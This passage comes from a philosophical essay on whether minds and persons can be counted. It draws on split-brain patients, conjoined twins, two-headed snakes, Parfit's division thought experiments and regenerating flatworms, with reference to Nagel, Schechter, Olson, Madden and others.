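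No one, it seems, could imagine all of a partially unified subject's experiences at once from a single point of view. This difficulty seems to go deeper than our inability to imagine how a bat experiences echolocation, since a bat presumably can. Schechter replies that nobody can imagine two entirely separate streams of consciousness from a single point of view either, and that this is no reason to deny that a patient has two. Schwitzgebel and Nelson say the objector's demand is contradictory, because it requires bringing together in one act of imagination experiences that are by definition not together. A creature whose head was unified with each of two arms, but whose arms were not unified with each other, might be able to remember or imagine its condition in an equally divided way.

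These replies answer the objection, but they give no reason to think partial unity is real. To show that it is, one would need to know whether a patient had one experience of a siren that both hemispheres shared or two experiences that were exactly alike. His behaviour would probably be the same either way. Hurley doubted that any objective fact could settle the matter.

In 2014 Schechter tried to answer Hurley by counting the brain's *control systems*, which use conscious information to guide behaviour. She proposed that if a content reaches all of them, there is one experience of it, and that there is a separate experience for each set of control systems that share most of their contents. Vogel found a case in which these principles conflict. Suppose two systems each have access to four contents but share only one. The shared content reaches every system, so there should be one experience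 of it. But the systems share too little to form one set, so there should be two.

Schechter thinks that partial unity makes sense but that split-brain patients are better described as two subjects. She argues that if L and R are different subjects, they can't have the very same experience, because an experience's identity depends partly on whose it is. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* suggests in reply that two subjects might share some brain tissue, and that activity in this tissue might be enough to produce an experience that belongs to both.

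### Nagel's five descriptions

Split-brain patients led Nagel (1971), in *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, to doubt that minds can always be counted. He considered five descriptions of a patient, which Salisbury sets out:

1. There is one mind, in the left hemisphere, and nothing in the right hemisphere is conscious.
2. There is one mind, in the left hemisphere, and the conscious events in the right hemisphere belong to no mind.
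3. There are two minds, and only one of them can talk.
4. There is one mind, whose contents come from both hemispheres and are strangely disconnected.
5. There is one mind in ordinary life, and there are two during experiments.

Nagel rejected all of them. He saw no good reason to deny the right hemisphere consciousness or a mind. If patients had two minds, it would be hard to explain how well they manage outside the laboratory. If they had one mind with disconnected contents, this would conflict with the assumption that a person can usually compare two things he is experiencing at the same time. The idea that a second mind appeared only during experiments seemed to him too convenient. He concluded that these patients had "no whole number of individual minds". The philosopher Derek Parfit came to the same conclusion, according to *Split Brains*.

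Nagel doubted that people could easily stop counting minds, since each of us thinks of himself or herself as one mind. He argues by elimination, so his conclusion is only as secure as his case against each description he rejects. Two minds that shared a head and eyes would usually see the same things, which could explain much of their cooperation. Salisbury observes that Nagel says only that a person can *usually* compare two experiences, which leaves room for a mind that sometimes can't. Godfrey-Smith, reviewing Schechter's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks she gives too little attention to the possibility that an experiment temporarily divides one mind into two.

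Salisbury holds that there may be no single right number. In her view, we count minds partly so that we can imagine what it is like to be someone. For a split-brain patient, it can be useful to imagine this both for the whole person and for each hemisphere separately, so the answers "one" and "two" need not conflict.

Schechter accepts part of this in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*. She says that no split-brain patient is a perfectly clear case of two minds in one body, and patients fall at different points between one mind and two. But she worries that people who call the number indeterminate tend to stop looking carefully at the evidence. She compares the weak connection between a patient's two sets of mental states to a narrow pass between two mountains.

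Her objection seems right, though limited. Dusk is neither clearly day nor clearly night, but this doesn't make midnight a borderline case. Nagel could be right about N.G., whose hemispheres were less independent, and wrong about TJ, the clearest case among the German patients.

### Joining two brains one connection at a time

Schwitzgebel and Nelson's argument does not depend on how any patient behaves. One version uses a case from Roelofs:

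1. Human beings are conscious because of how their brains and bodies are organised.
2. Imagine two separate conscious brains, which surgeons join one nerve connection at a time until there is a single conscious subject.
3. Either the number of subjects never changes, or there were never any subjects, or the number changes abruptly at some single connection, or there is a stage at which it is not definitely one or two.
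4. Few people will accept that the number never changes or that it was always zero.
5. An abrupt change is implausible, because one tiny connection would make the difference between one subject and two.
6. So there is probably a stage at which there is no definite whole number of subjects.

They add that anyone who insists on an abrupt change has to say that one would occur however two brains were joined. Water freezes suddenly, but even freezing has intermediate states when examined closely.

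They leave open how many subjects there would be at the intermediate stages. The number might be *indeterminate*, neither definitely one nor definitely two, or it might be *intermediate*, such as exactly 1.34, though they admit that it is hard to say what would make one fraction correct rather than another. They compare subjects with clouds. Sometimes you can count clouds, but sometimes a map of how they clump together would be more informative than any number.

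If they are right, it is a contingent fact that each person or other familiar animal has a whole number of subjects, perhaps because of how vertebrate brains happen to be built. The argument shows that other cases are possible, but not that an octopus or a pigeon is one of them. An octopus's brain might be connected to its arms well enough for there to be exactly one subject, even if a slightly different animal would be a borderline case.

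Someone who accepts integrated information theory can reject the fifth step, because that theory implies abrupt changes. Schwitzgebel and Nelson regard this as a reason to doubt the theory, but if there were strong independent evidence for it, one might reasonably accept the abrupt changes. Most other theories offer no such sharp line. Global workspace theory, for example, does not specify exactly how many of the brain's systems must receive a piece of information before it is conscious.

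Another objection comes from metaphysics. Some philosophers think that nothing is vague at the most basic level of reality, and some also think that the unity of experience is basic. If both views are right, it can't be vague whether two experiences are unified. Schwitzgebel and Nelson note that unity could still come in exact degrees. One can also deny that the unity of experience is basic, as they think the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work inspired their paper, would have done.

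### Subjects inside other subjects

Roelofs thinks much of the trouble comes from assuming that one conscious subject can't be part of another. In an essay for iCog, a cognitive science blog, Roelofs points out that nobody thinks this way about brains. A brain is one thing, and also several lobes and billions of neurons. If asked how many brains a split-brain patient has, we can say there is some reason to answer "one" and some reason to answer "two", and that nothing important depends on the choice. Roelofs proposes treating minds the same way. On this view, each hemisphere is conscious, and the whole brain is conscious because its hemispheres are conscious and suitably related. Cutting the corpus callosum makes the whole less unified.

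Nagel had considered a similar view. If a patient who behaves like one person can have two minds, he wrote, perhaps we all have two. And since surgeons could in principle also disconnect vision, hearing and speech within one hemisphere, perhaps each hemisphere contains several minds. "Where is one to stop?" he asked. Nagel meant this as a reason not to start dividing minds, but Roelofs accepts that each hemisphere is made up of smaller conscious parts.

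Integrated information theory's rule about overlapping systems excludes minds made of other minds. Roelofs suspects that such rules reflect a human habit of thought, which is much older than neuroscience. Descartes argued that the mind can't be material, because matter has parts and the mind has none. His argument fails if minds can be made of other minds.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson report that Roelofs goes further and holds that every collection of concrete things is a conscious subject. This avoids their argument about joining two brains, because the number of subjects would stay the same as the brains were joined. But an octopus, a snail and a pair of chairs would then each contain enormous numbers of subjects, so we would learn nothing about the octopus in particular by counting them. We would have to ask instead how unified and how intelligent each subject was, and Roelofs thinks the number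 of *intelligent* subjects does change gradually as the brains are joined.

Subjects might overlap without every collection being conscious. The sound of the motor could belong to both aliens even if a pair of chairs felt nothing. A whole brain's being conscious also does not imply that its parts are. Gottlieb and Fischer made a similar point about visual area V4.

### Disunity in everyday life

All these rules compare patients and animals with an ordinary person, whom they treat as the clear case of a single unified subject. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Disunity of Consciousness in Everyday Experience*, questions that assumption. He describes driving absent-mindedly along a familiar road while thinking about philosophy. His view of the road, the feeling of his hands on the wheel and his thoughts may hardly affect one another. Philosophers usually assume that he nevertheless experiences them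 all together, but Schwitzgebel sees little evidence for this.

Checking whether your experiences are unified might bring together experiences that were separate a moment before. Schwitzgebel compares relying on such checks to the mistake of a child who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever she opens the door. Memory doesn't settle the matter either. You may remember the road and the philosophy together now without having experienced them together, just as three balls now in your hand may have been in different places a moment ago.

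He suggests setting an alarm to go off at random and immediately asking whether your experiences just then were unified. When he tried this a few times, he found the question hard to answer. He tentatively thinks that unity comes in degrees and that complete unity may be rare, because the mind's processes mostly run side by side and only loosely influence one another. But this does not show that the experiences are disunified, as Sperling's viewers may have had a unified experience of letters that they could not report together. One reader of his post proposed instead that experience is always unified and introspection breaks it into pieces. This is hard to rule out if checking an experience can change it.

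If Schwitzgebel is right, counting the largest fully unified groups of experiences would give an absent-minded driver several subjects, and the number would change when he paid attention. Most people would reject the rule rather than conclude that the driver contained several subjects. They would then have to treat animals the same way. If a pigeon or an octopus had some experiences that were not unified with others, this would not be enough to show that it contained more than one subject.

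## Can one animal be more than one person?

Locke thought a human animal might be home to one person, to several over its lifetime, or to none. He imagined the soul of a prince, with all the prince's memories, entering the body of a cobbler whose own soul had just left. Everyone can see, he wrote, that the result would be the same person as the prince, answerable only for what the prince had done, but nobody would call him the same man. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014), Locke was trying to explain how the dead could rise on judgment day, as Christians expected, when corpses rot and other creatures take up their particles. If a person lasts as long as the same consciousness does, the same person can rise in a different body.

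The prince and the cobbler never share the body, since one leaves before the other arrives. A split-brain patient raises the possibility that one animal contains two persons at once. Whether this is possible depends on what persons are, and most philosophers who study personal identity give one of two answers to that question.

### Are we animals?

The *psychological-continuity view* descends from Locke. Its strongest support comes from an imaginary operation on the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain that includes both hemispheres. Suppose surgeons move your cerebrum into another human animal that has lost its own. The patient who wakes up remembers your childhood, has your character and plans, and believes he is you. The animal left behind may go on breathing, but it no longer thinks. Many people judge that you now have a new body. But the surgeons moved only an organ and left the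 animal behind, so it seems you were never the animal.

*Animalism* is the view that each of us is identical to a biological organism of the species *Homo sapiens*. Animalists allow that there could be persons that are not animals, such as gods or robots, and that some human animals are not persons, such as fetuses, which cannot think about themselves. Most animalists treat "person" like "teenager", a word that describes something for part of its existence. The philosopher Eric Olson (not the Olson who studied octopus arms) compares "person" with "locomotor", a word for anything that moves under its own power, such as a garden slug or a missile.

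Olson also did the most to popularise the main argument for animalism, the *thinking-animal argument*:

1. There is a human animal sitting in your chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. You are the thinking being sitting in your chair.
4. So you are that animal.

The first premise is hard to deny. So is the second, because it would be odd to say that porpoises think and human animals do not. Anyone who denies the third has to accept that there are two thinkers in the chair, and then explain how you could know which of them you are, or which of them owns property such as a car.

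Defenders of psychological continuity have answers, but each has a drawback. Sydney Shoemaker denies that animals can think. He argues that a mental state must tend to cause further states in the same thinker. After the operation, your earlier thoughts have their effects in whoever receives your cerebrum, so the recipient must be the thinker who had them, not the animal left behind. Lynne Rudder Baker says that an animal makes up a person as marble makes up a statue, and that the animal and the person share their thoughts. Gottlieb and Fischer borrowed her comparison with Michelangelo's *David*. Harold Noonan says that the animal can think "I am hungry", but that its "I" refers to the person.

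Each view conflicts with something that seems obvious. If you went with your cerebrum, then either the animal left behind never had a thought, or two things were thinking your thoughts before the operation. If you stayed behind, someone else has woken up with your memories. Madden (2024), in *Personal Identity and the Self*, tries to avoid the choice by suggesting that the animal itself goes with the cerebrum, temporarily reduced to a small part of itself, and that the body left behind is like a cutting from a plant. This would reconcile the two intuitions, but only if we accept that a cerebrum in a dish is an animal.

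### Two people with one body

The thinking-animal argument assumes that there is only one thinker in the chair. Suppose there were two, Ann and Beth, but only one animal. If both were identical to the animal, Ann would be Beth. So at most one of them could be the animal, and if neither had a better claim, choosing one would be arbitrary.

Dicephalic twins, who have separate heads on a largely shared body, come close to being two people in one animal. The best-known example is Abby and Brittany Hensel, who work as teachers. HowStuffWorks' *Abby and Brittany Hensel* lists two brains, two spinal cords, four lungs and three kidneys, but one liver, one bladder and a shared circulation. They also have two hearts. LADbible (2024) reports that Abby controls the right arm and leg and Brittany the left. Each has her own driving licence, but they receive a single salary. Abby told the BBC that they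 were "doing the job of one person", but she hoped to negotiate because they have two degrees and can offer two perspectives.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan, partly in work with Tim Campbell, uses twins like these against animalism. Francescotti (2022), in *Who are “we”?*, sets out their case, which has two stages:

1. The twins are two persons. Each has a private mental life, and each feels sensations only on her own side.
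2. There is only one organism. The organs work together inside a single skin, with one bloodstream and one immune system.
3. The twins can't both be identical to that organism, and neither has a better claim to it than the other. So neither twin is an organism.
4. The twins are not a fundamentally different kind of being from the rest of us.
5. So none of us is an organism.

Campbell and McMahan conclude that each of us is part of an animal, namely the areas of the brain that give it the capacity for consciousness.

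Some animalists reply that there are two overlapping organisms. The philosopher Matthew Liao defends this reply, and Olson has defended it for actual twins. The duplicated organs offer some support for it, as do the two brains, each of which helps to regulate the body. McMahan responds by imagining twins whose two cerebrums grow from a single brainstem, with nothing duplicated below it. Each cerebrum controls its own face and the limbs on its own side. There still seem to be two persons, but it is much harder to find two organisms.

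How many organisms there are depends partly on biology. If we count by fertilised eggs, the Hensels are one individual, but so are identical twins who live in different cities, which is plainly not what animalists mean. If we count by metabolism, or by what one immune system tolerates, the Hensels are again one. Madden objects that these tests suit plants as well as animals, and that an animal is also something that senses and moves as a unit. He compares the twins to two countries that abolish their shared border controls. Trade and travel unite them, but they are still two states because they have two governments. By the same reasoning, two animals could together make up a third organism that is not an animal. His account fits how animals live better than the immune test does, but it makes the number of animals depend on the number of independent minds, which is close to what animalism's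 opponents wanted.

The philosopher Stephan Blatti suggests that such twins are a borderline case, with more than one animal but fewer than two. Schwitzgebel and Nelson would accept this kind of answer for conscious subjects, but it fits the twins badly, because they do not seem to be a borderline case of two people. If each twin is identical to an animal, there should be exactly two animals.

Olson has also been willing to say that there is only one person where there is only one organism. The Hensels' two mouths would then express the thoughts of one badly divided thinker. Madden finds this hard to believe, and he is surely right, because the Hensels talk to each other and each can disagree with what the other has just said.

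Francescotti offers animalists a way to accept that there are two persons and one animal. Animalism already allows that some possible persons, such as a god or a robot, would not be animals. He argues that it should allow the same for some human persons. If scientists kept somebody's cerebrum alive and thinking in a tank, it might well be a human person, but it would hardly be an animal. So animalists can say that the twins are persons who are not animals, while most of us are animals. Madden compares this with jade. Jewellers use the word for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, because they look alike and serve the same purposes, and a stone can be nephrite even though some jade is not. Saying that the twins differ from us in this way would not insult them, because the law and morality can treat both kinds of person alike.

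This answers the first stage of McMahan's argument better than the second. If the twins are not animals, they are probably heads, brains or overlapping halves of a body. We all have heads and brains, so animalists still have to explain why we are not the same sort of thing as the twins.

In the split-brain case, it is harder to answer the argument by saying that there are two animals, because there was one before the operation, and cutting a few centimetres of nerve fibre does not seem to create another. Madden points out that if the original animal survived and the operation also created two new ones, there would be three. But it is easier to answer that there is only one person, since the patient walks, talks and makes plans much as he did before.

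### A snake that competes with itself

The problem can also arise without human persons. If two conscious subjects share one snake, they can't both be identical to the snake. Gordon Burghardt, a psychologist and herpetologist at the University of Tennessee, kept a two-headed black rat snake named IM for almost 20 years. He told Gizmodo that its heads seemed to have somewhat different personalities and often competed over food and how to get round obstacles.

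Burghardt and others tested whether the heads got hungry separately. *Feeding behavior and an oropharyngeal component of satiety in a two-headed snake* (1993) describes 20 sessions in which both heads ate mice until they were full. The left head consistently ate more, although the two heads presumably had the same genes. In ten further tests, the experimenters fed one head until it would take no more, then offered mice to the other, which ate in eight of the tests. Snakes swallow more slowly as they fill up, but the second head swallowed its first mouse faster than the first head had swallowed its last.

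The experimenters took this as evidence that sensations in the mouth and throat help to end a meal. They assumed that both heads were filling the same stomach, in which case a full stomach could not explain why one head stopped eating while the other went on. But X-ray films later showed that IM had two stomachs, so the first head may have stopped because its own stomach was full. This undermines the conclusion about the mouth and throat, but it doesn't affect the finding that the heads had separate appetites.

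A two-headed snake that lived for 17 years at Arizona State University had two necks but only one stomach (Mayell, 2002, *Life Is Confusing For Two-Headed Snakes*). Its heads moved independently and had trouble agreeing on which way to go, according to Ask A Biologist, the university's educational website. Mayell also reports that if one head of a two-headed snake smells prey on the other, it may attack the other head and try to swallow it.

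Scientists have described two-headed snakes both as one individual and as two. Paul Andreadis, a herpetologist who worked on IM, told Gizmodo that a two-headed snake "really is two individuals" because it has two brains. In their original paper, however, he and his colleagues had called IM a single subject, for want of a better word. Burghardt told Mayell that such snakes offer a chance to study control of "the same body with two nervous systems".

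If snakes are conscious, IM is a much better candidate for two subjects in one body than an octopus. Each head had a complete brain, and nothing suggests either could feel the other's hunger. The heads also wanted different amounts of food, and each tried to get the mouse for itself. Nobody has shown that one octopus arm tries to keep food from another, or goes on searching after the rest of the animal has eaten enough. Still, IM does not support the multitudes view, because two-headed snakes are rare accidents of development.

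### Which part of the animal thinks?

Animalists need a reason to say that the whole animal thinks, and not just its head. Madden asks us to imagine an accident that leaves somebody as only a living head, which goes on thinking. For a moment, the inside of this head could exactly match the inside of yours. If things that match on the inside must also think the same things, your head is thinking too. The same reasoning applies to your brain, your upper half, and all of you except your left leg.

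This is the *thinking-parts problem*, and it threatens the thinking-animal argument for animalism. By the same reasoning, there is a head in your chair, the head is thinking, and you are the thinking being in your chair, so you are a head. You can't be all these things, and the argument gives no reason to choose the animal. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen's drastic solution is that living organisms are the only things made of parts. On his view, there are particles where your head seems to be, but no head. Olson admits that this will appeal only to people who already accept van Inwagen's view.

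Madden considers two less drastic ways of finding the thinker. The first is to look for the smallest part of the animal whose condition is enough for a given experience. The whole animal would then have the experience only because a part of it does, as a car has a dent because its door does. This would make the hemispheres of a split-brain patient the thinkers, rather than the patient. But it would also give everyone else several thinkers. Hearing a trumpet need not involve the visual cortex, and seeing a pianist need not involve the auditory cortex, so Carmichael's experiences in the jazz club would belong to different small parts of his brain. The smallest part sufficient for an activity also isn't always the thing that performs it. A man could walk without one of his fingers, but it doesn't follow that the part of him without the finger is what really walks.

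Madden prefers to ask what the animal's mental systems are for. On the theory he develops, something has mental states if and only if it has systems whose function is to link its own inputs, outputs and other systems in the right way. He compares this to an intact car, in which everything except one door has an engine and wheels that move it around, just like a car that has lost a door. We don't count that part as a second car, because the manufacturer put in the engine to move the whole vehicle. Nobody designed human brains, but they exist because brains like them helped whole animals to survive and reproduce. So the thinker is the whole animal rather than its head.

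On this theory, a split-brain patient is probably one thinker whose thoughts no longer combine as they should. Madden imagines thick fog settling along the middle of a football pitch during a match. One team's players on the left can't see or hear those on the right, so each group attacks and defends by itself. They are still one team, because all the players are supposed to act together. Similarly, surgery may make each hemisphere work more or less by itself, but both still exist to guide the same human being.

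One objection is that we cannot describe such a patient without contradicting ourselves. If his left hemisphere intends to cooperate with the experimenter and his right does not, he seems both to intend to cooperate and not to. Madden replies that he intends to with one part of his brain and not with another. If everyone had only one hand, nobody would need to say which hand a person was waving with. If we then met a man with two hands, we would start to say that he was waving with his left hand and not his right, but we would still think that he was the one waving.

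Another objection is that each of a subject's experiences ought to make some difference to what it is like to be that subject. But if both hemispheres had exactly similar experiences, the patient could lose one hemisphere's experiences without any change in what it is like to be him. Madden answers that two things can each be enough for the same result. If Alice and Bob are both in a car, each makes it true that somebody is in the car, even though it would still be true if one of them got out.

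On Madden's theory, any experience in an octopus's arm would probably belong to the whole animal. The arm's nerve cord evolved because it helped octopuses find food and escape danger, so its function is to serve the octopus. But this would establish only whose experience it was. The octopus might still have one feeling in an arm and another in its brain without experiencing them together, the situation in which Schwitzgebel and Nelson count two subjects.

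The theory also has trouble with two-headed creatures. If IM was one animal, both its brains had the function of guiding that animal, so IM must have been a single disunified snake that fought itself for mice. The same reasoning would make the Hensels one thinker. To avoid this, Madden has to say either that the twins are two animals or that each twin's brain has acquired a new function, guiding her own half of the body. Both are possible, but we seem to decide first that there are two thinkers and then adjust the functions to fit. In the end, Madden allows that both of his ways of finding the thinker may be legitimate. On that view, a split-brain patient would contain two owners of experience in one sense and only one in another.

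### Two minds and one person

Elizabeth Schechter keeps the two minds but denies that they are two people. The title of *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* refers to how patients think about themselves, and her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each of the patient's two minds, L and R, can think about itself in the first person.
2. When L thinks "I", it means the whole human being, and so does R. Neither recognises the other as somebody else.
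3. They also lack the *ability* to tell themselves apart. L has no way of thinking about R as "you" or "that other one", as you can about anybody you meet.
4. To be a person, something must be self-conscious in a way that lets it deal with other persons as one among them.
5. L and R fail this condition individually. In their dealings with other people, they act as a single party.
6. So the human being is one person, and L and R are not persons in their own right.

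The argument explains why patients never blame somebody else for what the left hand does. It also fits Locke's idea that "person" is a word for beings we hold responsible. If a patient's left hand broke a vase, we would ask the patient to pay for it, and neither L nor R could rightly say that the other did it.

The argument depends heavily on the third step, since two people could be mistaken about who they were and still be two people. Suppose identical twins grew up believing they were one child. They would not be one person, because they could discover the mistake. Schechter claims that L and R are not in this position. They have the same body and usually see the same things, and R typically has little language in which to say that it is not L. But this makes personhood depend on a limitation. If R learned to tell its own actions from L's, and the two began to argue, Schechter's condition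 would seem to imply that there were now two persons, even without further surgery.

Another difficulty is saying what the one person is. Madden describes Schechter's L as everything in the animal except the right hemisphere, and her R as everything except the left. On this view, the thinker before the operation is the whole animal. Suppose that after the operation a surgeon also removes the right hemisphere. L loses nothing, because it never included that hemisphere, but the animal now has exactly the same parts as L. People who lose a hemisphere can still think, so the animal presumably can too, and there are now two thinkers in exactly the same place. This looks like the problem that animalists find in their opponents' views. Schechter could say that the animal thinks only because L does, but then it is less clear why the animal was a thinker in its own right before the first operation.

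Paleczny (2025), in *Phenomenal Self and Divided Brain*, also concludes that the patient is one person, but for a different reason. He argues that unified experience gives rise to the sense of a self, much as a cyclone's winds produce its eye, even though the eye seems to organise the winds. He thinks people find two persons in the patient because they assume the reverse, that a self holds experiences together. On that assumption, a single self that had both the KEY and the RING experience would have to unite them, and since they are not united, there must be two selves. Paleczny's argument removes this reason for counting two persons, but it gives little support for counting one. If each hemisphere has its own unified stream of experience, each might give rise to its own sense of self.

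### Twins who can tell themselves apart

If Schechter is right, two beings with connected brains should still be two persons when each can distinguish herself from the other. Tatiana and Krista Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head, and a band of tissue seems to connect their brains at the thalamus. Unlike the Hensels, each has her own organs and limbs (Grierson, *What does the future hold for the Twins Who Share a Brain?*), so animalists can count two animals as easily as two people.

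Information seems to cross between the twins. Grierson says that eight hours after they were born, Tatiana had an injection and Krista flinched. *A case of shared consciousness* (Cochrane 2020) collects later reports from documentaries and journalists. With her eyes covered, Tatiana can describe what either of Krista's eyes sees, and Krista can describe what one of Tatiana's sees. Each can tell where somebody is touching her sister. According to brain scans described in one documentary, Tatiana can move three of their arms and one leg, and Krista three legs and one arm, though their family says each can also move all four of her own limbs.

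Much of this evidence is informal. When Cochrane wrote, no scientific journal had published a detailed first-hand study of the twins. Even a well-known story about ketchup has two versions. Cochrane reports that Tatiana likes it and Krista tries to stop her eating it. Dominus, who spent five days with the family, writes in *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (2011) that Krista likes it and Tatiana tried to scrape the taste off her own tongue. The twins' neurosurgeon, who is also called Cochrane, ran one test when they were two. He covered one girl's eyes and flashed a strobe light at the other. Electrodes on the first girl's scalp picked up a strong response at the back of her head, where the brain processes vision. The result was the same when the girls swapped roles, but he did not publish it, and some neuroscientists think this kind of recording is too imprecise to show which part of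 the brain is responding.

The philosopher Cochrane argues that the twins probably share some experiences, so that when somebody strokes Krista's cheek, both girls have one and the same feeling. He reasons that particular parts of the brain produce particular conscious contents. The neurosurgeon's explanation of the strobe test suggests otherwise for vision. He thinks the signal divides at the thalamus and then travels to each girl's own visual cortex, which would more naturally produce two similar experiences, one slightly later than the other. After a fall from a sledge in which Tatiana landed on her buttock, Krista said that she felt it but that it did not hurt, which suggests a mixture of shared and separate experience.

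Whichever account is right, the twins meet the condition that L and R fail. They have different tastes and personalities, they sometimes fight, and they usually say "I" for one and "my sister" for the other. When a headache began, Krista said, "my sister has a headache," and moments later both were howling. If they do share experiences, two people can share an experience without being one person.

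But the boundary was not always clear when they were small. Once, when the twins were four, each was drawing on one sheet of paper and Krista said, "I have two pieces of paper." Both girls then agreed that she did. Dominus wondered whether Krista's "I" covered both of them. Krista may just have been counting the sheets on the table. Even if she did mean both of them, it would be strange to conclude that they were briefly one person. Schechter can avoid this conclusion because she requires only the ability to tell oneself apart from others, which Krista plainly had.

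### Creatures that never think "I"

Schechter's solution works only for beings that can think about themselves. A split-brain patient's two minds form one person because each takes itself to be the same human being. Suppose a surgeon cut a baby's corpus callosum. If Schechter's argument about adults applies, the baby might have two minds, but neither could yet think "I", so the baby would contain two minds but no person. Olson dates the start of personhood to about age two, so a year or two later there might be one person, though there would still be two minds.

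The same goes for animals that never reach that stage. IM's heads competed for mice, and each presumably treated the other as an obstacle or even as prey. But we have no reason to think that either had thoughts about itself. If IM contained two subjects, it still contained no persons.

The fake-arm experiment suggests that an octopus has a simpler kind of self-awareness, in that it treats its arms as its own. If it contained two subjects that both did so, we might say that it had one *bodily self*, meaning one body that every part of it protects. But sharing a bodily self would not make the two subjects one, just as L and R do not become one mind by both referring to the same human being.

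### Is an octopus a person?

An octopus's species does not prevent it from being a person under this definition. Locke discussed a parrot that could talk and reason. He thought we would not call it a man, however clever it was, because a man is a particular kind of animal, whereas a person is anything that can think about itself in a certain way. Olson's comparison with locomotors also implies that a person need not belong to a particular species.

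There is no good evidence that octopuses are persons in Locke's sense, though the experiments were not designed to find it and octopuses can't tell us how they think of themselves. Baker distinguishes two kinds of first-person perspective. A creature with a *rudimentary* one experiences the world from where it is, and can want things and feel pain. She thinks many animals have this. A creature with a *robust* one can also think of itself *as* itself, as a subject distinct from everything else, and Baker holds that only persons have it. An octopus that carries coconut shells for later use may well have some idea of what is going to happen, but it could expect to need shelter without thinking of itself as the same creature that picked up the shells. The mirror experiment shows only that octopuses can use reflections to find things.

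People also use "person" in looser ways. Madden notes that it can simply mean a human being, and that the law counts corporations as persons although nobody thinks a corporation is self-conscious. If a court granted an octopus legal personhood, that would not bear on how many minds it has.

Even if an octopus contains no persons, we can still ask how many organisms, agents and subjects of experience it contains. It is one organism by every biological test Madden considers, and probably one agent when it chooses a den or learns a maze. How many subjects of experience it contains is a separate question. Schechter's way of reconciling two minds with one person cannot settle that question if there is no person.

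This question also matters to animalists. The philosophers Andrew Bailey and Alexander Pruss argue that dogs, cats and other higher mammals have their mental states in their own right, not through some smaller thing inside them, and that we do too, because we are animals of the same sort. If an octopus housed several subjects, it would have its experiences only through them. Their argument could still hold, because it concerns mammals. But we could no longer safely assume that an animal has experiences in its own right just because it behaves as one creature.

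## What happens to identity when an animal is divided?

Some insects keep moving after they are cut in two. In *De Anima*, his book about what makes living things alive, Aristotle observed that each half can sense as well as move. He inferred that each half also has desires, because whatever can sense can feel pleasure and pain. By "soul" he meant roughly the abilities that make a body alive. He took the insects as evidence that these abilities do not each have their own place in the body, since a cut does not leave sensation in one half and movement in the other. He compared the insects with plants that survive being divided, and wrote that the soul of such a plant is "actually one, potentially many" before the division.

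This gives the number of souls before and after the cut, but not whether either half is the original insect. Elsewhere in the book, Aristotle adds that the halves have souls of the same kind but do not share one soul. The halves are therefore distinct from each other, but one of them could still be the original. He also says it is no surprise that they soon die, because they lack the organs to maintain themselves.

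### Why two successors cannot both be the original

Identity is a one-to-one relation. If the front and back halves of a divided insect were both the original insect, they would be the same insect as each other. But they are in different places, and one can die while the other lives, so at most one of them can be the original. Often there is more reason to count one piece as the original, for instance because it contains the brain, and division becomes a puzzle when the reasons are equally strong for both.

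Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, built a human case of this kind in steps:

1. People survive when a stroke or an injury destroys one hemisphere.
2. A man with a dying body would survive if surgeons moved his healthy brain into the body of his identical twin, whose own brain was beyond saving.
3. So he would also survive if they moved only half of his brain and destroyed the other half.
4. Now suppose the surgeons put each half into a different brother, and both operations succeed. Each of the two people who wake up remembers the man's life, has his character and believes he is the man.

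Parfit called this last case *My Division*. Speaks (2018), in *Personal identity and division*, lists the possible outcomes: the man survives as one of the two people, as the other, as both, or as neither. The two people have equal claims to be him. Someone who believes in souls could say that his soul goes to one of them at random, but both would remember his life equally well and neither could find out which was him. Survival as both breaks the one-to-one rule, unless the two are a single person with two bodies and a divided mind. That is hard to accept, because they could move to different countries, quarrel and never meet again.

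Parfit concluded that the man ceases to exist. But he thought this nearly harmless, because the man's relation to each of the two people is the same as in the third step, where he survived with half a brain. Parfit (1993) argued again that identity is not what matters in survival, because identity is one-to-one and the man has what matters with two people at once. Parfit believed that psychological continuity is what matters, and Brueckner objected that he had assumed this in order to prove it. Parfit answered that he had not yet mentioned psychological continuity when he gave the argument. The argument requires only that whatever makes half a brain good enough in the third step is still there when both halves succeed.

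Speaks gives a numerical version. Suppose only a hemisphere transplant can save you, and each hemisphere's operation has a 60% chance of success. If a double success means you cease to exist, trying both operations gives you a 48% chance of surviving, while trying only one gives you 60%. Someone who cared only about identity should therefore refuse the second operation. Most people would presumably want both, because there would then be an 84% chance that at least one person wakes up with their memories and plans. But some may choose both because they don't believe a double success would end their existence.

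The philosopher David Lewis tried to defend the view that identity is what matters in survival. As Parfit explains Lewis's reply, two people existed all along and shared their early stages, much as two roads can share a stretch before a fork. On this view, the two people in My Division stop sharing a body and thoughts, but nobody ceases to exist or becomes two people.

One problem with Lewis's view is that the number of people in a room today would depend on an operation next year. Lewis can say that for everyday purposes we count people who share their present stage as one. Parfit's objection is harder to answer. Because Lewis's two persons share their present stage, that stage is psychologically continuous with both of their futures. If one of them dies the day after the operation and the other lives for forty years, the one who dies first has, today, the relation that matters in survival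 to forty years of life that he will not live, so identity and what matters again fail to coincide.

Lewis's view also puts two persons in one undivided body. Unlike the two minds that Wigan thought everybody has, these persons have exactly the same thoughts until they separate, so no experiment could tell them apart before then. On a similar account, a flatworm that is going to split tomorrow would be two worms today, but there would not be two sets of experiences.

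Hermida's *Thought experiments, sentience, and animalism* cites the objection that My Division is impossible in principle, because nobody could divide a brainstem and keep both halves working. Hermida thinks we are sentient organisms, and that the brainstem both regulates a human body's life and supports its most basic feelings. Parfit could change the story so that each brother kept his own brainstem and received only a hemisphere, but on Hermida's view the people who woke up would then presumably be the brothers.

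### Flatworms that grow new heads

Planarians, a group of freshwater flatworms, often reproduce by splitting in two, and the tail piece grows a new head and brain within a week or so. The head piece keeps the old brain, so it seems to have the better claim to be the original worm. In 1959, however, James McConnell and his colleagues reported that worms regrown from tails remembered what the whole worm had learned. Other laboratories had mixed results, and most researchers eventually gave up the subject.

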